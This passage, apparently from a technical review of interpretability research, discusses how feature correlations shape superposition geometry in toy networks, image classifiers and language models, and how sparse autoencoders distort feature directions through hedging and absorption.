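A circle or a map by itself is also weak evidence of its cause. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the shape matches how often the features occur together. This test works when the inputs are uncorrelated by design. It is less decisive for months in a language model, because months co-occur in calendar order and the model may also need their positions in the year to answer questions about dates. Either cause would produce the same circle, and they could act together. Removing the circle and checking whether date calculations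 fail, as in the table, would test whether the model needs it for those calculations, but would not rule out co-occurrence as a cause. Prieto and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

The distinction affects the debate about whether networks represent features as single directions. In the bag-of-words network, each month is one direction with one value, and the months form a circle only because of how those directions are arranged. This is a counterexample to the view of some researchers that circles are evidence against single-direction features. Value-coding features may be a real exception to a stricter form of the idea, in which scaling a direction makes its feature stronger. Doubling a cosine instead gives a different angle or no angle at all.

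### How the result changes the 2022 account

Elhage and colleagues introduced interference as a problem that needs nonlinear filtering. The ReLU networks of Prieto and colleagues still rely on this filtering to store most of the words they can recover. Positive overlap between correlated features had also appeared earlier, in the hexagon. Prieto and colleagues add an explanation of when such overlap is useful and demonstrate it on data whose correlations nobody designed.

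The pattern of correlations also explains why PCA merges correlated partners in the 2022 data but keeps the months apart. The two partners of a pair have identical correlations with every other feature, so the component they share represents both in the same way. Each month has its own pattern of neighbors, so January and February get different directions even when a network keeps only two shared components. Two dimensions are still far too few to recover which of the twelve months are present.

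Costa and Tolooshams point out in a follow-up that "constructive" interference may raise or lower the error. They measure the interference between two features by multiplying their dot product by the average product of their activations, so features that never occur together have none. A positive result means that the two contributions reinforce each other. For example, if two features are both 1, and their directions have length 1 and a dot product of 0.5, each reads as 1.5, so the positive interference is harmful. If the squared lengths shrink to 2/3 and the dot product to 1/3, the angle stays the same but each reads as exactly 1, so the interference is useful.

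Their theory predicts this amount of shrinking. In sparse autoencoders whose encoder can scale its directions freely, the scale should fall below 1 when other active features add to a reading on average. If they add half the feature's own value, the predicted scale is 1/(1 + 0.5), again 2/3. The learned scales in their experiments followed the prediction closely. Costa and Tolooshams see a parallel between these smaller scales and the effect of weight decay in the bag-of-words networks. Both weaken directions or readings, and correlated features can make up the difference.

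Shi and colleagues conclude from the two bodies of work that features that often occur together may need separate directions or may help each other through positive overlap, depending on the distribution of the features and the training objective as well as on correlation. Prieto and colleagues say they have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates. They describe their setting as intentionally simple and name networks that use different weights for writing and reading as a next step.

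The results could differ considerably in networks with separate encoder and decoder weights. In the tied networks of this section, a positive dot product between two directions always adds to both readings, whether or not that helps. Costa and Tolooshams found that in sparse autoencoders with separate weights, the decoder directions of features that are often active together kept a positive overlap, while each feature's encoder direction picked up almost nothing from the other feature.

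## Whether separately trained networks arrange features alike

If the data determine which features overlap, networks trained on the same data should arrange their features alike, even if they start from different random weights. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this could make mixed neurons harder to find. Correlations strongly influenced which features shared directions in their toy models, so two networks might both form a neuron that responds to, for example, cats and cars. Researchers would then miss that neuron if they looked only for neurons without a counterpart in the other network. That method could work if networks grouped features at random, because a second network would probably have no neuron for the same mixture.

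### Comparing neurons

Without correlations, networks do form different mixtures. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of toy networks on 64 independent features of density 0.1, changing only the random starting weights. The networks had 8, 16 or 32 neurons, each with a ReLU. Considering only the features that both networks represented, Longon and colleagues matched each neuron with the most similar neuron in the other network. Almost all of these best matches had a correlation below 0.5. For comparison, a neuron that mixes features 1 and 2 equally has a correlation of 0.5 with one that mixes features 2 and 3. (This calculation is an illustration, as are the others in this section unless a paper is named.)

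The networks still shared much of their information. When Longon and colleagues compared the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, the match rose sharply for networks with 16 and 32 neurons but fell for those with 8, perhaps because those networks had too few features in common. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) likewise argues that two networks can share a set of features but compress it differently, which lowers their measured similarity even though no information is lost.

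Longon and colleagues' toy features were independent, so their experiment gives a baseline for the 2022 prediction but doesn't test it. Real text contains many correlations. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared language models trained from five different random seeds, recording every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They found each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models, averaged these values, and called the neuron universal if the average exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5. In one medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed. Across the three models they examined this way, between 1% and 5% of neurons did.

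The universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that represents a single feature. The activations of most other neurons roughly followed a bell curve, as expected if each neuron added up many features. Comparing networks therefore seems to separate single-feature neurons from those that combine many fairly well, contrary to the 2022 prediction.

But feature correlations could still have some influence. If two neurons each mix ten independent features equally and share five of them, their correlation is 0.5. These neurons would fail the test, even though they share far more features than expected by chance. Gurnee and colleagues can therefore rule out nearly identical mixtures for most neurons, but not that networks tend to group some of the same features.

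Angles between features are a better basis than neurons for comparing how separately trained networks arrange features. Rotating all the feature directions of a ReLU output model changes its neurons but not these angles, so two such models can have identical arrangements and no matching neurons.

### A controlled test of three kinds of correlation

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) compares how separately trained networks arrange features while varying the correlations in the data. The same group ran the bag-of-words experiments.

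The input contains one or more numbers as evidence for each of n classes, and the correct answer is the class whose numbers have the largest sum. A linear layer compresses the input to m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and a second linear layer produces a score for each class. The network has no ReLU and trains on cross-entropy, so it has to score the correct class highest but doesn't have to reconstruct the input. It learns roughly one direction per class and writes and reads the evidence along that direction, so each class acts as a feature with a known direction.

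Stevinson and colleagues generated the inputs in three ways. In the uncorrelated condition, all inputs were independent. In the paired condition, they coupled each input of one class with an input of another, so both were active together. In the global condition, they arranged the classes in a ring and picked a random position on it for each sample. The probability that a class was active followed a cosine wave around the ring, so neighboring classes were often active together.

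For each condition they trained ten networks from different seeds, which gives 45 pairs of networks. They calculated the cosine between every two class directions in a network, then correlated these cosines with the corresponding ones in another network. A score of 1 means that the networks agree about which classes are relatively close and which are far apart. These are the average scores:

| Classes and dimensions | Uncorrelated | Paired | Global |
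|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes in 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes in 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The uncorrelated networks scored 0.17, which is higher than expected. If the data are symmetric across classes, no pair of classes is more likely to be close than any other, so separately trained networks should score zero on average. The cause is unclear, but it could be chance differences between classes in shared training data. For the other conditions, 0.17 is still a better baseline than zero, and pairing raises agreement over that baseline by only 0.08 in the largest networks.

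One reason is that pairing doesn't constrain most of the angles between classes. With 6 classes, it links 3 of the 15 possible pairs, but with 90 classes, it links only 45 of 4,005. The global condition affects every angle because any two classes are a definite distance apart on the ring.

In the reconstruction models from earlier sections, several ways of pairing features can also be equally good. Suppose four equally common features occupy the ends of two perpendicular axes. If the features are independent, all three ways of pairing them are equally good, and two networks that each learn one at random have an expected agreement of 0. If the features form two correlated pairs, partners should not be opposite each other, which leaves two equally good arrangements and an expected agreement of 0.25. If they form two exclusive pairs, only one arrangement is best, and the agreement is 1. For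 two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the expected agreement is 0.05.

The 2022 prediction therefore depends on the kind of correlation. The rule that correlated features should not oppose each other doesn't determine which other feature each one should oppose, so separately trained networks could satisfy the 2022 rules and still group different features together.

When Stevinson and colleagues plotted networks with two dimensions, paired classes were consistently at right angles, like the correlated pairs in the 2022 work, while the other angles varied between seeds. A two-dimensional layer doesn't require this arrangement, since correlated partners in the 2022 hexagon were only 60 degrees apart.

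The difference may come from the task. If two paired classes have directions of length 1 with dot product g, and the total evidence for each is a and b, their scores differ by (1 − g)(a − b). The closer the directions, the harder it is to tell which class has more evidence. But if the directions are opposite, similar amounts of evidence nearly cancel, and other classes can score nearly as high. Right angles are a compromise between these two problems, though this argument doesn't show that exactly 90 degrees is best.

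Stevinson and colleagues explain the results as "interference avoidance", meaning that features are arranged so that those often active together interfere less. This fits the paired classes but explains the ring less clearly, because in two dimensions a class can't be at right angles to all the classes that often accompany it. The fixed order around the ring resembles the circle of months, which Prieto and colleagues explain by helpful interference. The agreement score can't be used to tell which explanation is right, since it measures only whether networks have the same arrangement.

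Adversarial examples that work on more than one network are a second sign of shared geometry. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give the wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that such examples might work on several networks if correlations shape the arrangement of features. Stevinson and colleagues found that adversarial examples designed for one network succeeded on another 5% of the time in the uncorrelated condition, 33% in the paired condition and 98% in the global condition.

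### Image classifiers

In the same study, Stevinson and colleagues then used four standard photograph datasets with 10 to 200 classes. They inserted an m-dimensional layer just before the class scores and trained five networks from different seeds for each value of m. They again compared the cosines between class directions.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, agreement across seeds fell from 0.99 with two dimensions to 0.80 with ten. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it rose from 0.90 with 40 dimensions to 0.99 with 200. Similar classes, such as cat and dog, tended to be close together.

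At its widest, the layer had one dimension per class, so the networks could have placed all the classes at right angles. They still agreed at 0.80 or above on every collection. A shortage of dimensions therefore can't fully explain the shared arrangement.

The score doesn't depend on how large the differences between cosines are, so it can be high even when the classes are almost evenly spaced. With ten dimensions on CIFAR-10, the average cosine had a size of 0.12. Ten directions spaced as far apart as possible all have cosines of −0.11, so these networks may have been close to even spacing. If so, the score of 0.80 mostly reflects similarities in how the networks departed slightly from even spacing.

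### Why exclusive classes can be close together

Each photograph in CIFAR-10 has one label, so "cat" and "dog" are mutually exclusive. The toy models tend to represent mutually exclusive features in opposite directions, so they don't explain why the image classifiers place cat and dog close together.

All five networks place cats closer to dogs than to trucks, and this shared arrangement must come from the photographs. Label statistics can't explain it, because the ten classes are equally common and mutually exclusive, so the label "cat" has the same relation to "dog" as to "truck".

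Stevinson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They attribute the arrangement to correlations in the representations that reach the final layer, and they think these correlations probably resemble the pattern of the network's mistakes. A photograph of a cat contains fur, ears and a tail, which are also evidence for a dog, so evidence for the two labels often occurs together even though the labels never do.

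The training loss makes the angle between the cat and dog directions depend partly on this shared evidence. Suppose a network gives a photograph a 50% probability of being a cat and a 40% probability of being a dog, with the rest divided evenly among the other eight classes. The cat and dog scores must then be about 0.2 apart, and both must be at least about 3.5 higher than the others. If the two directions were exactly opposite, the scores would be negatives of each other, apart from any biases, and could never both be high. Both can easily be high if the directions are close together. This also makes it harder to separate cats from dogs, but that adds little to the loss if the network often can't tell them apart anyway.

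If this explanation is right, the shared arrangement should disappear when a network stops confusing the classes. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with a network pretrained on about 14 million other images. After further training on CIFAR-10, it reached close to 100% accuracy. The classes were about equally spaced, and their order varied randomly between starting points. The labels were as mutually exclusive as before, so the change supports the explanation based on shared evidence.

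However, this check is informal because the paper describes the loss of order without giving an agreement score. The pretrained network also differed from the others in more than its accuracy. A more direct test would measure how well a network's rate of confusing two classes predicts the angle between them.

The original classifiers also trained with Mixup, which blends two photographs and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another and divides the label accordingly. Their labels were therefore not strictly exclusive during training. The usual versions of both methods pick the second photograph at random, so they wouldn't pair cats with dogs more often than with trucks.

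The classifiers' final layer receives evidence for each class, and evidence for different classes can be present together, so the classifiers don't contradict the toy result for exclusive features. But they show that knowing which labels exclude each other isn't enough to predict the geometry. Similarly, the months in word-embedding models still formed a circle when no two months shared a sentence. The same difficulty arises in predicting the geometry of language models, whose possible next tokens also exclude one another.

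### Shared overlap in language models

Comparing the angles between features is harder in language models, because the features' directions are unknown. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate these directions in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. On a poster for the ICLR 2026 conference, Gong and colleagues state that superposition in large language models is not random and that features with no obvious connection overlap in similar ways across models.

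Each autoencoder has 32,768 latents. Gong and colleagues measured interference as the cosine between two latents' directions. To measure similarity of meaning, they had a language model write a short description of each latent, then compared the descriptions numerically. They selected pairs with a cosine above 0.4 but a description similarity below 0.2, and kept the 459,229 for which the other model had a similarly described pair.

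A cosine of 0.4 is about ten times the typical size for random directions in layers this wide, so the overlaps within each model are not accidental. It is harder to judge whether the two models share these overlaps more often than chance, because a single dictionary of this size contains about 537 million possible pairs and a match requires only similar descriptions. Comparing the number of matches with the number from randomly shuffled pairs would help answer this.

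Gong and colleagues used two language models to label whether the features in each pair had any plausible connection. At least one model labeled 27.7% of pairs as connected. The two models' labels matched for 81% of pairs, but largely because both models usually labeled pairs as unconnected. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41 for the Pythia pairs and 0.22 for the GPT-2 pairs.

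In another test, one of the models compared a strongly overlapping pair with a weakly overlapping pair whose descriptions were about equally similar. It chose the strongly overlapping pair as more related in 64.3% of 3,800 comparisons. So some of the apparently unrelated overlaps probably reflect a connection that the short descriptions miss, but the effect is modest.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether overlaps found in the small models could influence larger ones. They placed text that activates an overlapping feature before a prompt, then counted how often words of a target type, such as scientific terms, rose into the model's top 30 predictions. Among the larger models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct showed the largest improvement over random text, from 42.2% to 48.2% for scientific terms. For colors, none of the three larger models differed significantly from random text.

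The effect was also inconsistent in the small models that supplied the overlaps. For scientific terms in Pythia-70M, text chosen for strong overlap succeeded 23.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for random text. Changing the larger models' activations directly succeeded more than 95% of the time for several types of word. This is weak evidence that the models have the same overlaps, because in the small models the success of this method barely depended on how much the features overlapped.

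None of these experiments tests whether co-occurrence is the cause. Gong and colleagues do not measure or vary how often the paired features are active together. They suggest co-occurrence as the explanation for one pair, "Beethoven" and expressions of frustration, because texts about the composer may also discuss his suffering and deafness. Other pairs have a simpler explanation. A feature for playing cards overlaps with one for economics papers, apparently because an economist is named Card. Two models could share that overlap because they process the same string of letters, even if playing cards and economics rarely occur together.

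The selection also includes only positive cosines, which excludes features that share an axis in opposite directions, half of what the 2022 account predicts. To test co-occurrence, researchers could count how often two features are active together in each model's training text and check whether that count predicts their cosine, positive or negative, among pairs with similar frequencies and no spelling in common.

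## How correlation distorts the features that sparse autoencoders find

That test would have to use cosines between the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), as most evidence about angles in language models does, because the true feature directions are unknown. An SAE can get the directions wrong, and its errors depend on which features occur together. Co-occurrence could therefore predict the cosines between latents even in a network where it has no effect on the features themselves.

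### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE turns a network's activation vector h, which has m numbers, into a much longer list z with one entry per latent. Most of these entries are zero. It then rebuilds h from the list:

z = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

σ is a ReLU or a similar function. The encoder, W_enc, determines when each latent is active. Each column of the decoder, W_dec, is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, and researchers usually take it as their estimate of a feature's direction.

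Training minimizes the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping most latents inactive. Some designs add an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' values. Others, such as BatchTopK, keep the largest values and set the rest to zero. L0 is the average number of active latents per input.

This objective does not compare latents with features, because the training data contain only h. If mixing two features lowers the error or the penalty, training will favor the mixture.

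### Dictionaries that are too small

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied an SAE with a single latent and two orthogonal features, A and B, whose values were always 0 or 1. Ideally, the latent would represent one feature and ignore the other.

A short calculation shows why it often doesn't. (It is an illustration, as are the others in this section unless a paper is named.) Suppose the latent is 1 when A is active and 0 otherwise. The SAE then has only two possible outputs, and the squared error is lowest if each is the average of the activations it has to reconstruct. Without A, that average is B's direction times the probability of B, and the decoder bias supplies it. With A, the average is A's direction plus B's direction times the probability of B given A. The latent has to supply the difference between the two averages:

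w_A + [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] w_B

The latent therefore includes some of B whenever A makes B more or less likely. These are the four cases that Chanin and colleagues trained:

| Relation between A and B | P(B given A) | P(B without A) | Predicted direction | Direction after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | A | A |
| B occurs only with A | 0.2 | 0 | A + 0.2B | A plus about a quarter of B |
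| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | A + 0.1B | A plus some B, if the L1 penalty is low |
| Anticorrelated | 0.1 | 0.2 | A − 0.1B | A minus some B |

In the independent case, the trained bias contained B's direction with a weight of 0.2, as the calculation predicts.

Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "feature hedging". A higher L1 penalty prevented it only for the positively correlated pair. In that case, a latent that includes B is also active when B occurs alone, which increases the penalty. In the other two mixed cases, including B doesn't make the latent active more often. With a second latent, the SAE recovered both the correlated and the anticorrelated pair.

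Hedging resembles the merging that occurs in a network with too few dimensions, but in hedging the network keeps A and B fully separate and only the SAE mixes them.

A real SAE probably has fewer latents than the network has features, so some hedging is likely. To measure it, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training both the original and extended versions on the same text. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part. On the language model Gemma-2-2b, old latents shifted more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. The shift was much larger in small SAEs but never reached zero, even with 65,536 latents. However, comparing with random directions is a lenient test, because language-model activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Old and new latents might therefore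 share directions of change for reasons other than hedging.

### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if it is allowed to use too few of them at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives an example with two features, A and B. A occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with B on another 40%, and the SAE can use only one latent per input. If its latents match A and B exactly, it misses one feature whenever both occur, which gives an average squared error of 0.4. Replacing the latent for A with a 3:2 mixture of A and B lowers the error to 0.154.

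Changing the second latent instead works even better. If the latents point along A and A + B, one of them always fits the input exactly, so the error is zero. The two latents then have a cosine similarity of 0.71, although A and B are orthogonal.

In one experiment, they trained SAEs on five orthogonal features, each active on 40% of inputs, so an average of two were active at once. The first feature was correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. With an L0 of 2, the SAE found all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each included some of the first feature, even though training had started from the correct solution. A feature's weight in another feature's latent was positive when the two were positively correlated, negative when they were negatively correlated, and zero when they were uncorrelated.

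Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that if some inputs have more active features than the SAE may use, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. But the proof assumes an SAE without biases and gives positive mixing for any two features that sometimes occur together, including independent and anticorrelated ones, so the evidence for negative mixing comes from the experiments. The trained SAEs probably behave differently because they have a decoder bias. As in the one-latent calculation, the bias supplies the average activation, so a latent only has to represent departures from it.

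An SAE that mixes features together can have a lower reconstruction error than the true dictionary. In a larger test with 50 features and an average of 11 active, an SAE limited to five active latents had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. Yet every latent in the trained SAE was a mixture of features. Raising the limit during training didn't fully repair an SAE that started with too few active latents, but one that started with too many still found the right features.

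### Average overlap between latents

Two latents overlap if both include part of a third feature. If their own features are orthogonal and each latent has a cosine of 0.3 with the shared feature, the cosine between the latents is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. This is small, but about four times the typical cosine between random directions in 2,000 dimensions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose the average absolute cosine between latents as a warning sign. In the 50-feature experiment, this average was lowest when L0 was 11, the true number of active features. It was still lowest near 11 when they represented the 50 features in 40 dimensions.

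They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the latents were most useful for classifying text near that value. The overlap had a clear minimum for Llama, but for one layer of Gemma it stayed nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values. The measure is therefore more useful for detecting an L0 that is too low than for finding the right one. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

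Low overlap is a risky measure of SAE quality when studying how a network arranges its features. In these toy models, the true directions were either orthogonal or overlapped in ways unrelated to correlation. If a network places correlated features close together, as in the bag-of-words experiments, an accurate SAE should reproduce that overlap. Choosing the SAE with the least overlap could then hide the effect researchers are looking for.

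### When one feature implies another

The word "short" always starts with S, so a feature for "short" never occurs without a feature for "starts with S". Ideally, an SAE would activate a latent for each feature on this word. But it can activate just one by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and turning the "starts with S" latent off. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this "feature absorption".

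Let A be the general feature and B the specific one, with orthogonal directions of length 1. The proof in the paper varies the degree of absorption, δ, from 0 to 1:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | w_A − δw_B | w_A |
| Specific latent | w_B | w_B + δw_A |

When only A is active, the general latent is 1 and the specific latent is 0. When both features are active, the general latent falls to 1 − δ and the specific latent is 1, so the output is (1 − δ)w_A + (w_B + δw_A) = w_A + w_B. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases for every δ, but the latents sum to 2 − δ when both features are active, so the L1 penalty favors full absorption (δ = 1).

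Part of this saving comes from the specific latent's decoder direction getting longer as δ increases. Many SAEs fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. In those SAEs, the latents' values add up to 1.41 under full absorption instead of 1, which is still less than the 2 without absorption.

The cosine between the two decoder directions is δ/√(1 + δ²), which reaches 0.71 under full absorption. Such a pair would pass the 0.4 cutoff that Gong and colleagues used to select overlapping latents, even if the network had stored the two features at right angles.

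Absorption can occur even when B doesn't always imply A. In a toy experiment where B occurred with A 95% of the time, Chanin and colleagues found partial absorption. The general latent's activation was 1.00 when A occurred alone but only 0.67 when both occurred.

They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2b. One latent was active on most words that start with S, but on "short" a latent for that word was active instead. The cosine between the "short" latent and the "starts with S" direction, which they estimated with a separately trained classifier, was only 0.12. But the "short" latent was so strongly active that it contributed about as much of that direction as the general latent normally did. Removing the direction from the "short" latent also removed that latent's effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, and it was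 more common in wider and sparser ones.

A larger dictionary therefore reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. In Matryoshka SAEs, the latents form nested groups, and each group must reconstruct the activations without the latents outside it. A small group has no room for a latent for "short", so its latent for "starts with S" has to stay active on that word. But a small group is also a small dictionary, and the later *Feature Hedging* experiments showed that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Giving the inner groups less weight in the loss made the two errors nearly cancel in a toy model with one general and three specific features. It also improved several benchmark scores on Gemma-2-2b, though no single weighting can remove both errors for every feature.

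### Combinations instead of parts

An SAE may also learn frequent combinations of features instead of the features themselves. A small experiment tested this on the ReLU output model with two pairs of mutually exclusive features, x₁ and x₂, and y₁ and y₂. Every input contained exactly one feature from each pair, so each feature had a density of 50%. The model stored the two features in each pair at opposite ends of an axis, as the pairing argument predicts even for features this dense. The experimenters then trained SAEs on the model's two-dimensional activations.

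Most of the SAEs learned the diagonals between the axes, such as the one between x₁ and y₁, instead of the four features. This was expected when the two active features always had equal values, because every activation then lay on a diagonal. But the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly when the two values were independent.

The L1 penalty explains this. Suppose the active features have values a and b. Four latents along the axes reconstruct the activation perfectly with a total value of a + b, which averages 1. Four latents along the diagonals also reconstruct it perfectly, but their values add up to √2 times the larger of a and b, which averages 0.94. The diagonal latents therefore have a slightly lower penalty.

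Inputs with only one active feature favor the axes. When values are independent, the four true features have the lower penalty once such inputs make up more than about 22% of the data. In the experiment, SAEs found the true features more often when 75% of inputs had only one active feature, but not reliably. The remaining failures probably occurred because training stopped at a poor solution, a known risk in such small models.

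A commenter objected that learning the diagonals isn't a failure, because the activations don't show which directions the experimenters chose. The objection is clearly right when the two values are always equal, since x₁ and y₁ then behave as one feature. When the values are independent, the activations fill a square whose sides are parallel to the original axes. A method that looks for independent values could use this shape to recover the axes, but PCA could not, because the variances are equal. Identifying the original features therefore requires an assumption about how features behave, and the assumption behind an L1 penalty is wrong for these data.

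When latents learn combinations of features, the angles between them can also be misleading. If "red", "square" and "circle" have orthogonal directions, latents for "red square" and "red circle" have a cosine of 0.5 because they share "red". If each image contains only one shape, these latents are never active together, even though their directions overlap strongly.

### Separating the network's overlap from the SAE's

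A high cosine between latents that are often active together can come from the network, the SAE or both. The sign of the cosine doesn't help much in telling these apart, because an SAE can create a weaker version of the toy networks' pattern from orthogonal features. If the latent for A includes B with a weight of 0.2 or −0.2, its cosine with a correct latent for B is about equal to that weight. An SAE can also hide overlap between the network's features, since some SAE designs favor orthogonality among latents that are active together.

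Synthetic data with known features offer the clearest control. The standard dataset in *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations, hierarchies and mutually exclusive features. Its feature directions are drawn at random and then pushed slightly apart, regardless of which features occur together. If an SAE trained on these data had higher cosines between latents that are often active together, that pattern would have to come from the SAE. Researchers could then compare its size with that of the same pattern in a language model.

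The benchmark's results already suggest that this effect is likely. Stronger correlations between features improved the SAEs' reconstruction but slightly worsened their detection of individual features, as expected if latents mix correlated features. The best SAE reached an F1 score of about 0.88 (F1 measures detection accuracy, with a maximum of 1), while classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974. However, nobody knows how strong the correlations between a language model's features are, so the effect there may differ in size from the one on synthetic data. Checking that an SAE can detect real overlap would also require a second synthetic dataset in which correlated features overlap by a known amount.

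Using only the best SAEs is difficult because they are hard to identify. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited a standard set of quality scores and found that two of them could fall during training, as if an untrained SAE were better. When he compared four similar designs, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, which hedging improves.

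His audit also included deliberately broken SAEs, one of which had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. Shuffling would also be a useful control in a study of angles, because it leaves the set of cosines unchanged but removes any connection with which latents are active together. It can show how strong a relation could arise by chance, but not whether a real relation comes from the network or the SAE.

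Estimating a feature's direction from labeled examples involves no sparsity penalty, but correlation can still distort the result. A common method is to take the average activation on examples with the feature and subtract the average on examples without it. When A and B are orthogonal binary features, using this method for A gives exactly the direction calculated above for the hedging latent. Choosing examples so that B is equally common with and without A removes the error.

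Researchers could use the same idea to test an SAE directly. They could select inputs on which two labeled features are independent, train a new SAE on those inputs, and compare its latents with those of an SAE trained on ordinary text. Both SAEs would be trained on the same network, so if the angle between the two latents changed by more than it usually varies between training runs, the change would come from the SAE rather than the network. The selected inputs would have to leave other features' frequencies and correlations largely unchanged, since these can also alter the latents.

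## How features are arranged in trained language models

Most of the feature directions that researchers have measured in language models come from sparse autoencoders and have the errors just described. Even with a better autoencoder, whether two features occur together would depend on the unit in which researchers count them, such as a token or a whole passage. Features that never occur on the same token can be correlated across passages.

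### Counting by token or by passage

A language model computes a separate activation vector at each token position. "January" and "February" are mutually exclusive at the token level because they never fill the same position, but they are correlated at the paragraph level because a paragraph that mentions one often mentions the other.

Suppose a tenth of all 256-token passages discuss dates. Each of these contains "January" once with probability one half, and "February" once with the same probability, independently. Other passages contain neither. (This calculation is an illustration, as are the others in this section unless they name a paper.)

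| Unit | Both present | Exactly one present | Correlation coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0% | 0.04% | −0.0002 |
| Passage of 256 tokens | 2.5% | 5% | 0.47 |

In the earlier calculation with two binary features and one dimension, opposite directions were best unless both features were present in more than 20% of the cases where either was. Here, the two months are never present on the same token, so if we count by token, the toy model would put them in opposite directions. But both are present in a third of the passages that contain either, so if we count by passage, it would merge them.

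The toy model's argument is about interference within one activation vector, which favors counting by token. But a token's vector can also hold information about other words. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, can carry forward an earlier mention of January, so a later vector can record both January and February. Near the output, the vector also has to predict the next word, and after "the meeting is in" several months should have a high probability. "The current word is January", "this passage has mentioned January" and "the next word may be January" are three different features, and only the first is strictly exclusive with its February counterpart.

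### Whether co-occurring features lie close together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, directly compared the co-occurrence of latents with their positions. They used an SAE trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with about 16,000 latents, of which an average of 41 were active per token. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted two latents as co-occurring if both had activations above 1 somewhere in the same 256-token block.

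They sorted the latents into groups, which they call lobes, based on these counts and without any information about direction. With two lobes, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

They then tested in two ways whether the lobes also occupy different regions of the activation space. First, they regrouped the latents by the cosines between their decoder directions and measured how much the two groupings agreed. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction. Of the five co-occurrence measures they tried, the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation coefficient for on/off variables, matched the geometry best. With it, the agreement between groupings was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled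 labels, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the level for random directions.

These numbers leave almost no doubt that co-occurrence and direction are related, but they don't measure how strongly, because with thousands of latents even a weak relation can fall far outside the range expected by chance.

The lobes could also exist while almost all latents stay nearly orthogonal. Suppose every latent in the code lobe has a cosine of 0.3 with one shared direction and is otherwise random. As in the previous section's example, two such latents typically have a cosine of 0.09, which is an angle of about 85 degrees. A classifier could still identify the lobe almost perfectly from the shared direction, because a random direction in Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only 0.02 with it. The result therefore doesn't settle whether co-occurring features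 are close together or nearly orthogonal, since latents can form a distinct lobe as a group even when most pairs of them are nearly orthogonal.

Measuring co-occurrence by block makes the result harder to compare with the toy models. An average latent in this SAE is active on about 0.25% of tokens. If its activity were independent across tokens, it would appear in about 47% of blocks. Real latents are burstier and appear in fewer blocks, but two latents can still share many blocks without ever being active on the same token. A lobe of code features may therefore consist largely of features that are active in the same documents but on different tokens. The phi coefficient can also barely detect mutual exclusion between rare features, as the first section showed for correlation coefficients in general.

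According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) both used UMAP to draw two-dimensional maps of SAE latents and found that latents with similar meanings lie near each other, in contrast to the nearly orthogonal directions of the 2022 toy model. The 2025 study instead counted how often latents occur together and tested statistically whether those that co-occur also lie near each other.

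Li and colleagues also looked at the overall shape of the set of latent directions. Random directions would spread about equally in every direction, but the spread of the latents fell off steeply from one principal component to the next, most steeply in the middle layers. This fits the idea that many latents share a few common components. However, the spread fell off much more steeply for the latents than for the model's activations, so the SAE may have contributed, for example by absorbing a general feature such as "this is code" into many specific latents. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms.

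### Whether exclusive features lie opposite each other

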